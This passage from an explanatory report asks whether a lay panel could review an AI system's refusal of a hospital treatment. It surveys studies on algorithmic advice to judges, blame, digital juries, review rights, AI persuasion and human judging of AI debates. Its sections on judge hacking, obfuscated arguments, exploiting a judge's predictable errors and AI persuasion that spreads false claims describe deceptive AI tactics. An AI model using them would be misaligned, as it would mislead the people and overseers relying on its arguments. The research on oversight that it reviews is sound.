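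The judges were not measurably more accurate when they saw the algorithm's recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that always following the algorithm would have produced more errors than letting the judges decide without it, particularly by imposing cash bail on people who would not have offended.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different algorithm, in a large mid-Atlantic city. Across 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

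To find out whether those overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used these lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look worse.

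Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10 per cent did better. Averaged over all the judges, overriding the algorithm raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The two studies may conflict partly because they made different comparisons. The Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while judges who didn't see its recommendations imposed it in 25 per cent. An algorithm can be good at ranking people by risk and still make many errors because its designers set the threshold too low. Comparing the judges with the algorithm at the same release rate removes that problem. The algorithms and courts also differed, so a hospital can't infer from either result how its own system would compare with its panel.

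The judges who beat the algorithm seem to have made better use of information it lacked. The others gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In the hospital dispute, a biological reason to expect a different response could be useful information that the AI lacked, while a recent news story about a computer's mistake would be a distraction.

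Finding the people who can tell the difference would be hard. The better judges had similar experience and political affiliations to the rest, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge, which was enough to estimate the share of good judges but not to reliably identify which ones they were. A hospital would have far fewer decisions from each panel member.

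Laboratory studies of people without legal training have found similar results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, partly because those who already agreed with it had nothing to change. In an experiment by Green and Chen, algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate, but the algorithm alone was still significantly better. Advice can therefore help lay people even when letting them reject it makes the final predictions worse.

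### Finding an error and assigning fault

People may also defer to an algorithm because it protects them from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared judges' bail decisions with and without algorithmic recommendations. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. The results fit the idea that judges expected less blame for a mistake when they could point to the recommendation if the defendant reoffended. A panel member who feared blame for an expensive mistake might similarly uphold an AI's refusal, even if she thought it was probably wrong.

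Whether a decision was wrong and who is to blame for it are separate questions. The hospital's refusal could be wrong even if everyone had acted carefully, because doctors had treated too few patients with the subtype to know that the drug worked. It could also be right even if the hospital had carelessly bought an untested system. The panel only has to decide whether the refusal was wrong, but members who are angry with the hospital or the patient may find it hard to ignore blame.

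Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people assign fault when generative AI is involved in causing harm. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each working alone on two of four invented cases. In one case, an AI system deleted important business data from a shared server. The victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the person using the system, the company that deployed it and the system itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case.

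The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had given the same first answer in a case about a leaked manuscript, but they redistributed the AI's share differently:

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
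| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One participant gave the AI's entire share to the company. Another raised everyone's share in proportion. The third blamed the victim and the user much more and the company less, although the company had deployed the system.

If the company should take on all of the AI's share of the blame, people moved some of that share to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI. If everyone's share should rise in proportion, the figure is 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence that people shifted blame towards the victim or user, since someone who scales up the remaining shares need not have changed their view of either. It may still include some ordinary inconsistency, because Nguyen and colleagues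 had no comparison group that answered twice without the new instruction.

This result applies to the hospital only by inference, because its panel would not be dividing up fault. But if the patient had left her subtype off a form, members who felt that a person, not a computer, must be to blame might hold that against her, even though the omission would have no bearing on whether the drug could help her.

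AI advice can also change how people judge the person who receives it. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to assess the liability of a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice about a drug dose. When the system recommended the standard dose, accepting the advice reduced the doctor's risk of liability. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose brought no similar protection. This suggests that participants were not strongly averse to algorithms. If they had been, they would probably have given doctors credit for rejecting the unusual advice.

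### Digital juries

Social media companies use algorithms and paid contractors to decide which posts to remove, and users often dispute the results. Fan and Zhang proposed in 2020 that *digital juries*, small groups of users, should settle such disputes. They tested this with 82 people in groups of six. Some jurors voted without discussion, while others first talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes. Participants considered the juries more legitimate and trustworthy than a decision by the platform alone, but no more effective. They disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform or only advise it.

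Pan and colleagues asked 93 Facebook users to rate decisions in other people's disputes. Each participant saw four decisions about contentious posts and read that a contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a digital jury had made them. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, and there was no clear difference between juries and algorithms. When asked which process was most impartial, 51 per cent chose the algorithm and 18 per cent the jury. Participants' ratings depended more on whether they agreed with a decision than on who had supposedly made it.

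These studies measured whether people accepted the juries and did not test whether the juries were right. Pan and colleagues assigned the decisions at random and deliberately chose posts that divided opinion, so they had no correct answers to compare the decisions with. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 3,000 Americans, also studied legitimacy.

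Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) came closer to measuring reliability in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*. They reconvened the same jurors under different pseudonyms, so that they did not realise they had already met. The juries were about as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened their initial majorities. As in Saks's mock trials, consistency does not show that the verdicts were right.

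The closest example to the hospital's panel is a medical insurance platform whose users vote on one another's contested claims. *Unravelling Online Public Jury and Fairness on Digital Platforms*, by Zeng, Yang and colleagues, examines how the platform's juries work and whether their judgments are fair. The disputes concern insurance claims in general, so they do not test how well lay people correct an AI.

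### Legal rights to human review

Some laws let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision, but the main ones in Europe and the newest in the United States do not require a lay panel. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people subject to certain fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. UK law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, requires similar safeguards.

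The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* would cover the hospital's refusal, because it applies to decisions about access to health care that an automated system materially influences. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It gives people a right to "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision, but only as far as this is commercially reasonable. The organisation using the system appoints the reviewer, who must have training, consider the primary evidence and have the authority to override the decision. The patient could also ask the hospital to correct a record that gave the wrong subtype, but the law does not require the hospital to correct a prediction or score.

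The reviewer must not "default to the system output", which amounts to a legal ban on automation bias. The ban may be hard to enforce, because a reviewer can often agree with a system without deferring to it. The Wisconsin judges' decisions matched the algorithm's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, though the judges hadn't seen them.

Five untrained people would probably not meet Colorado's requirements. A hospital there could still ask a lay panel for its opinion, as long as a trained reviewer examined the evidence and made the decision.

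## How AI advocates could sway a lay panel

A lay panel would learn about the dispute mainly from two AI systems, each trying to win. The research on juries involved human witnesses and lawyers, but AI advocates can present arguments faster, draw on more facts and don't get tired. Several large experiments have measured how persuasive they are.

### Persuasion without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between AI and skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

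| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded people to give a charity about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did.

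The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, the coached debaters tied with it. These limits also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

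The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Judging by the reported increase after coaching, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, found that roughly halving the length of the AI's replies left most of its effect intact. The effect dropped sharply only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. An AI advocate limited to short statements could therefore still be very persuasive if it had the right facts.

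Other research suggests that AI persuasion is weaker outside such experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise contrasts strong effects in studies with a lack of evidence for them outside them.

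This does little to reassure the hospital, because its panel members have to listen. A hearing is much more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of occasional remarks. The panel also votes straight away, before the persuasion has time to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

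### More claims, less accuracy

An advocate that persuades by supplying facts would do little harm if the facts were true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. About 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but whatever made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate.

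Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. The average combination made about six, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate.

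The false claims may be a by-product of this kind of persuasion rather than the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. An AI advocate rewarded in training for winning may therefore produce more claims of every kind, including false ones, without trying to deceive anyone.

People seem to be poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, listeners were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). If one side made 22 claims and 30 per cent were false, the hospital panel would hear six or seven false statements from that side. The opposing AI would have to find and refute them while also making its own case.

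An AI that argues unopposed seems to gain little advantage from being right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The systems could substantially raise or lower belief, and the accurate side had no consistent advantage. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, so an AI advocate's accuracy may depend more on whoever builds and instructs it than on its audience.

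### How the weaknesses of juries might help an AI advocate

Mock jurors relied more on an expert's credentials when his testimony was hard to follow. An AI advocate might similarly gain from sounding authoritative when the panel can't follow the biology. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar effect in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asking 369 people to read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had changed how one side presented its case, but not the facts of the story. They did this equally often for the right side and the wrong side.

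The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. Afterwards, only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified which side had been altered. The effect may be smaller in a typical debate, because the researchers kept only changes that had already swayed at least one AI judge. None of the four kinds of change they tested had a statistically reliable effect by itself.

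Presentation can therefore sway people even when they hear both sides. It may sway them more when the subject is difficult, but this is an inference from the jury research, since Liu and colleagues did not vary how hard the stories were. Courtroom experience gives the inference some support. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), American public defenders told interviewers that judges and jurors tended to trust forensic software uncritically. One said that a newer, more complex program was harder to challenge than an older one.

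Statistical framing could help an AI advocate sway the panel. The AI attacking the refusal could say that patients with the subtype benefited three times as often as other patients. The defending AI could reply that the whole objection rests on two extra successes. Both statements would be true, so an automatic fact-checker would pass them. The evidence that framing matters comes from experiments on DNA matches and psychiatric risk, so applying it to AI advocates is an inference. Framing effects are probably among the easiest weaknesses for an opponent to correct, since restating a number takes one sentence.

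A persuasive AI could adapt its case to each listener's prior beliefs, but Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that personalising arguments added only about 0.4 points to their effect. The hospital's advocates would also address five people at once, so they would gain more from attitudes the whole panel shared, such as distrust of computers.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems adapt to what a judge already believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, described a judge's outlook to four models and let them choose which side of a moral or political question to defend. The models tended to pick the side the judge would favour, even though the researchers had designed the judge to disagree with the models. The hospital assigns the sides, so its systems couldn't choose one to suit the judge. A system that changes its position to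 suit a judge might also change its reasons, but this is an inference, and the judge in the experiment was itself an AI.

Beliefs about AI can also affect how people respond to its arguments. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. All of them were talking to an AI, but some believed their partner was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they thought an AI couldn't change its mind. The hospital's panel would know that both advocates were AI systems, so its members might question them less than they would question a lawyer, although the opposing AI would do some of the arguing for them.

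An AI may also be better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that these conversations could make people more confident. If this is also true of panels, a burden of proof would give the defending AI an advantage, because it would only have to make members unsure about the objection, while its opponent would have to convince them.

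Majority pressure could then enlarge a small gain. Suppose each member of the panel is equally likely to favour either side, and one AI's presentation raises its chance of winning each vote by 8.6 percentage points, the gain measured in the detective debates. If members vote independently and the panel follows its first majority, that side's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 66 per cent. The 66 per cent figure is an inference from how juries behave.

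In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues measured majority pressure in panels of AI judges. In seven-member panels of copies of one model, members in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while members in an incorrect minority switched to the right answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models with different assigned backgrounds, where the rates were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent respectively. If human panels behave the same way, a misleading advocate would gain most from deliberation when the members think alike.

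The last weakness is that the advocates may be unequal. If the hospital used an AI system and the patient had a human lawyer, the results for the elite debaters suggest that she would be at a serious disadvantage in a written hearing. Two AI systems might also be unequal. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven they tested and Grok the least. These differences were measured with advocates arguing alone, so their effect on a contested hearing is an inference.

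Using the same model on both sides removes that difference but may leave another. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that models won more often when they defended what they already believed. If both advocates were copies of the model that had refused the patient, the patient's copy would have to argue against its own belief in every dispute. This would help the panel when the refusal was right, but would give the patient the weaker advocate when the refusal was wrong, which is the error the panel exists to correct. The evidence is limited because the judge was an AI and the questions had no correct answers. A second AI judge that compared the arguments directly even preferred those that went against the model's beliefs.

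### Judge hacking

So far the advocates have benefited from people's weaknesses more or less by accident. Training could make this systematic and lead to judge hacking, because it reinforces any argument that wins, even one that wins only because the judge made a mistake. The AI doesn't need a theory of human psychology for this to happen.

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury may reduce the danger.

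The debate about prime numbers, which is recursive because it repeatedly splits the question, shows why systematic errors are so damaging. Suppose a dishonest AI overstates the number of primes below a billion by one, and the judge wrongly believes that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. Each time the AI splits the range, it can assign the false count to the half that contains 91, until the dispute narrows to that number and the judge sides with the AI. The judge could be right about every other number below a billion and still decide the debate wrongly. This strategy depends on the AI being able to predict her mistake, which it couldn't do if her mistakes were random.

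A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to her reliability against an opponent who can choose the question. Whether a panel's members make the same errors also matters more than how many errors they make. If each of five members is wrong about 1 in every 100 claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong on only about 1 claim in 100,000. A dishonest AI would find such claims much harder to discover, but a debate that could end on any of a billion claims would still contain about 10,000 of them. If all five members make the same mistakes, the panel is as easy to exploit as one person.

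The clearest evidence of judge hacking comes from AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues) reports that models trained against an AI judge learned to fool it into giving high rewards for bad answers. An AI trained on human verdicts might learn to fool a lay panel in the same way, but this is an inference. The 2025 persuasion experiments come closest to testing it. Training that favoured replies likely to change people's minds made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

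### Flaws that neither side can find

A debate can go wrong even if the judge makes no mistakes. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described how this can happen with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can point to.

Suppose the AI attacking the refusal gives a biological explanation with 100 plausible-looking steps. The defending AI has good reason to think the conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one step is wrong, but it can't tell which. If it challenges a step at random, it will probably pick a sound one and lose the exchange. Questioning the attacking AI wouldn't help, because it may not know where the flaw is either. The panel can't reject every long argument, because some true conclusions need one, and nobody would find a flaw in those arguments either.

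This undermines the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An AI can build such an argument with fairly little computing power, while finding the flaw may take far more than either side has. Researchers have therefore looked for a form of debate in which an honest model can win without more computing power than a dishonest one, a goal that *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* explains.

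Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In outline, it works like this:

1. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of them and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues in the same way on that claim, until it reaches something the judge can check.

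The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the hospital dispute, it could give each of the 100 steps a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 37 per cent, so the explanation no longer supports overturning the refusal. The prover can't easily challenge these estimates, because it hasn't identified the wrong step either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent if the arguments are stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The 100-step explanation isn't stable, because raising each step's chance of being true from 99 to 99.9 per cent would raise the chance that all are true from 37 to 90 per cent. If a true conclusion had no stable argument, the honest side might be unable to establish it.

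The theorem also concerns idealised debaters and a judge who can reliably check the final claim. The hospital's panel would struggle to decide whether a step in molecular biology was 99 or 99.9 per cent certain. Prover-estimator debate is therefore a possible answer to obfuscated arguments, but it doesn't make up for a panel's lack of knowledge.

### What an equally able opponent can do

In most of the persuasion studies, a single AI addressed a listener without an opponent. The hospital's panel would also hear a second AI with the same abilities and a strong incentive to expose the first one's mistakes. If one side made 37 claims in a few minutes, the other could check them just as quickly, which no human lawyer could do. The results for single advocates may therefore greatly overstate how much either side could sway a panel.

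Some evidence supports this. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues report that adding an opponent during training reduced judge hacking. When they deliberately weakened the AI judge, one more round of rebuttal let it nearly match the stronger judge's accuracy. If people respond similarly, a reply would most help a panel that couldn't have judged the dispute unaided.

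An AI's advantage over people was also much smaller in a formal contest. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered the model Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Five people rated each debate. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same for convincingness and evidence.

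The opponent is probably only part of the reason for the difference. Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, and the later experiments used much stronger models. The debates also had a fixed number of turns, which may have given the model less opportunity to overwhelm its opponent with information.

In the detective debates, presentation swayed people even though the other side replied. This is weaker evidence against the value of an opponent than it seems, because Liu and colleagues changed only one side's speeches and left the opponent's as they were in the original debate. The opponent therefore could not point out what the altered side was doing. The 88 participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. An opponent who drew attention to the manipulation might have helped more people to discount it, though the participants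 who noticed it may simply have been better judges.

Even a capable opponent can miss the flaw, or find it and fail to convince the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues examined the mistakes of AI judges in 20 combinations of models, tasks and procedures. In 14 of them, at least 70 per cent of the mistakes were wrong answers that the judge accepted. In the hospital's case, the equivalent mistake would be to leave a wrong refusal in place. The AI critics also sometimes made up objections, especially to computer programs. Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges should check objections rather than take them on trust. A lay panel can check an objection about a patient's record, but often can't check one about the biology.

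## Experiments in which people judged debates between AIs

In experiments on debate, people have judged best when the debaters could support their claims with evidence the judge could trust.

### Debates about a story

Early experiments used stories because researchers could control how much of the text each person saw. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The judges had 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it. Some also saw extracts the writers had picked as evidence, and others saw both the extracts and the arguments. The extracts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

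One possible reason was that neither writer had replied to the other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes to choose each answer. The arguments still didn't help the judges, who chose the right answer 72.2 per cent of the time with them and 74.8 per cent without them.

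In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judges. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right after 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right after 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and was poor at defending wrong answers, which made it less able to mislead judges as a consultant.

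*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and found a clear benefit with AI debaters. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after debates and 78 per cent after consultancies, compared with 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the two answers. These judges were more practised than jurors would be. The researchers trained 30 people, kept the 21 who performed best, and gave them several weeks of practice before the test.

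### Why the hidden story matters

Hiding the story from judges ensures that the debaters know something the judges can learn from them. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could search the story themselves, so they may have had less to learn from the arguments.

The story also lets the judge catch some lies. Khan and colleagues' software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text. They point out that without this check, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not tell. In their tests with AI judges, accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and was highest when they could only quote. The arguments around the quotations seem to have helped the wrong side more than the right one, at least with AI judges.

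Consultants could quote the story too, so quotations alone don't explain why debate did better than consultancy. The human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment quoted slightly more per round than the debaters did. But a dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that would expose him, as happened in about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage.

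Part of the hospital dispute resembles these experiments, because the 25 patients' records are like the hidden story and the hospital could have software confirm that each quotation from them is genuine. The biological explanation is different because the two AI systems could quote research papers about it, and a genuine quotation can still come from a bad study. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would extend to scientific disputes that draw on a much larger body of evidence.

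### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues compared debaters of different strengths, using AI judges. As the debaters became more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. In consultancy, where one AI argues unopposed, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate.

If this continued to hold, a hospital would have less reason to fear very persuasive advocates, as long as it always used two. But the models tested were far weaker than today's, and the stronger ones among them also used more verified quotations. So persuasiveness may have gone together with accuracy because these debates rewarded good evidence. That might not happen in a dispute where nobody could verify the evidence.

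Better debaters would also prevent only some of the judges' mistakes. Michael and colleagues examined the debates between people in which judges had chosen the wrong answer. In 46 per cent of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a stronger debater might have found. But in 38 per cent, the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge had missed it. Some debates had both problems. In a quarter of the wrongly judged debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

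Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or only read a finished debate. This is surprising given OpenAI's informal debate, in which a layperson misunderstood the question and nobody noticed. Questions may help mainly when a judge is confused about what she is deciding, which was probably rare in Khan's experiment because the judges had practised for weeks.

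### Judges who already have an opinion

Almost nobody has a prior opinion about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing research, and the judge could question them. (The researchers also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.)

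Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 61.4 per cent before and 60.0 per cent after.

Among people with mainstream views, debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from judges who had been right at the start. Judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6 per cent of all debate sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent of all consultancy sessions. Among sessions that began with a correct answer, the figures were about 13 and 36 per cent. Under both procedures, judges corrected a wrong answer in roughly 15 per cent of sessions. The presence of an opponent therefore protected judges from misleading arguments but did not make them more likely to correct a mistake.

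When a lone AI consultant argued for the wrong answer to people with mainstream views who had first answered correctly, only about 40 per cent kept their answer. The hospital's panel might overturn many correct refusals if it heard only from an AI that attacked them.

Sceptics were right 69.0 per cent of the time after debate and 64.3 per cent after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues did not find a statistically reliable difference between sceptics and people with mainstream views in how much they benefited from debate, so the evidence that it helps sceptics less is also weak. After debate, sceptics were nearly as accurate as everyone else, so a hospital would have little reason to exclude people from its panel merely for holding unusual views.

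### Debates about unfamiliar technology

The closest test of a lay panel is the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, which included experiments with 507 people. The researchers chose ten technical topics that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of more specific statements to debate.

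One topic was supersonic aircraft. The false general belief was that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement was that the government had funded research into such flights but decided they were not viable.

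Participants first chose between the two general beliefs, and the researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half had started with the false one. Participants then chose between the specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again. The debaters had no hidden document to quote, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

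Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 41.3 per cent were right beforehand and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The changes of mind show the difference more clearly:

| Procedure | Started wrong and switched to the right answer | Started right and switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
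| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People who read a debate were about three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, while people who heard a consultant abandoned both about equally often. Hearing a consultant also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 points but did not improve accuracy.

The headline gain probably overstates the benefit of debate. The people who judged debates started 10 points lower than those who heard a consultant, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was only 9 points higher, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

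Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion, and their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent and from 50 to 54 per cent. Across the three experiments, the accuracy of the 324 people who read a debate rose from 48 to 59 per cent. Fifty-eight of them switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, which is strong evidence that the debates helped. About 10 points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than 16.

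Carro and colleagues also asked people about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. Accuracy was 58 per cent, up from 51 per cent, but not reliably better than guessing. The researchers suggest that what people learned carried over to related questions, but the evidence for this is thin.

The debates may also have been easier to judge than the hospital's would be. To stop the two sides from converging, the researchers told one debater to argue consistently from the true general belief and the other from the false one. In the aircraft debate, one side had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed, while the other could point to Concorde. The hospital's AI systems could agree on every fact about the 25 patients and disagree only about what those facts imply.

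### Accuracy and the evidence available

The table compares the experiments that included both debate and consultancy with human judges.

| Experiment | Evidence the AI or human advocates could offer | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Verified quotations | 78% | 80% |
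| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations to research | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | The model's own knowledge | 58% | 49% |

Judges were least accurate when they had no evidence to check, but the experiments also differed in other ways that may explain part of the decline. Many of the people who judged technology debates started with a false belief, and each saw only one debate, while the judges of the story debates had practised.

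Carro and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Kenton and others, AI judges did little better with debate than when answering the question directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. The technology experiment suggests that people can benefit from debate even when no text is hidden from them. But if they are right less than 60 per cent of the time, the benefit is too small to make a single judge reliable.

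### Voting after a debate

Carro and colleagues found that people's answers were more accurate when combined. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards.

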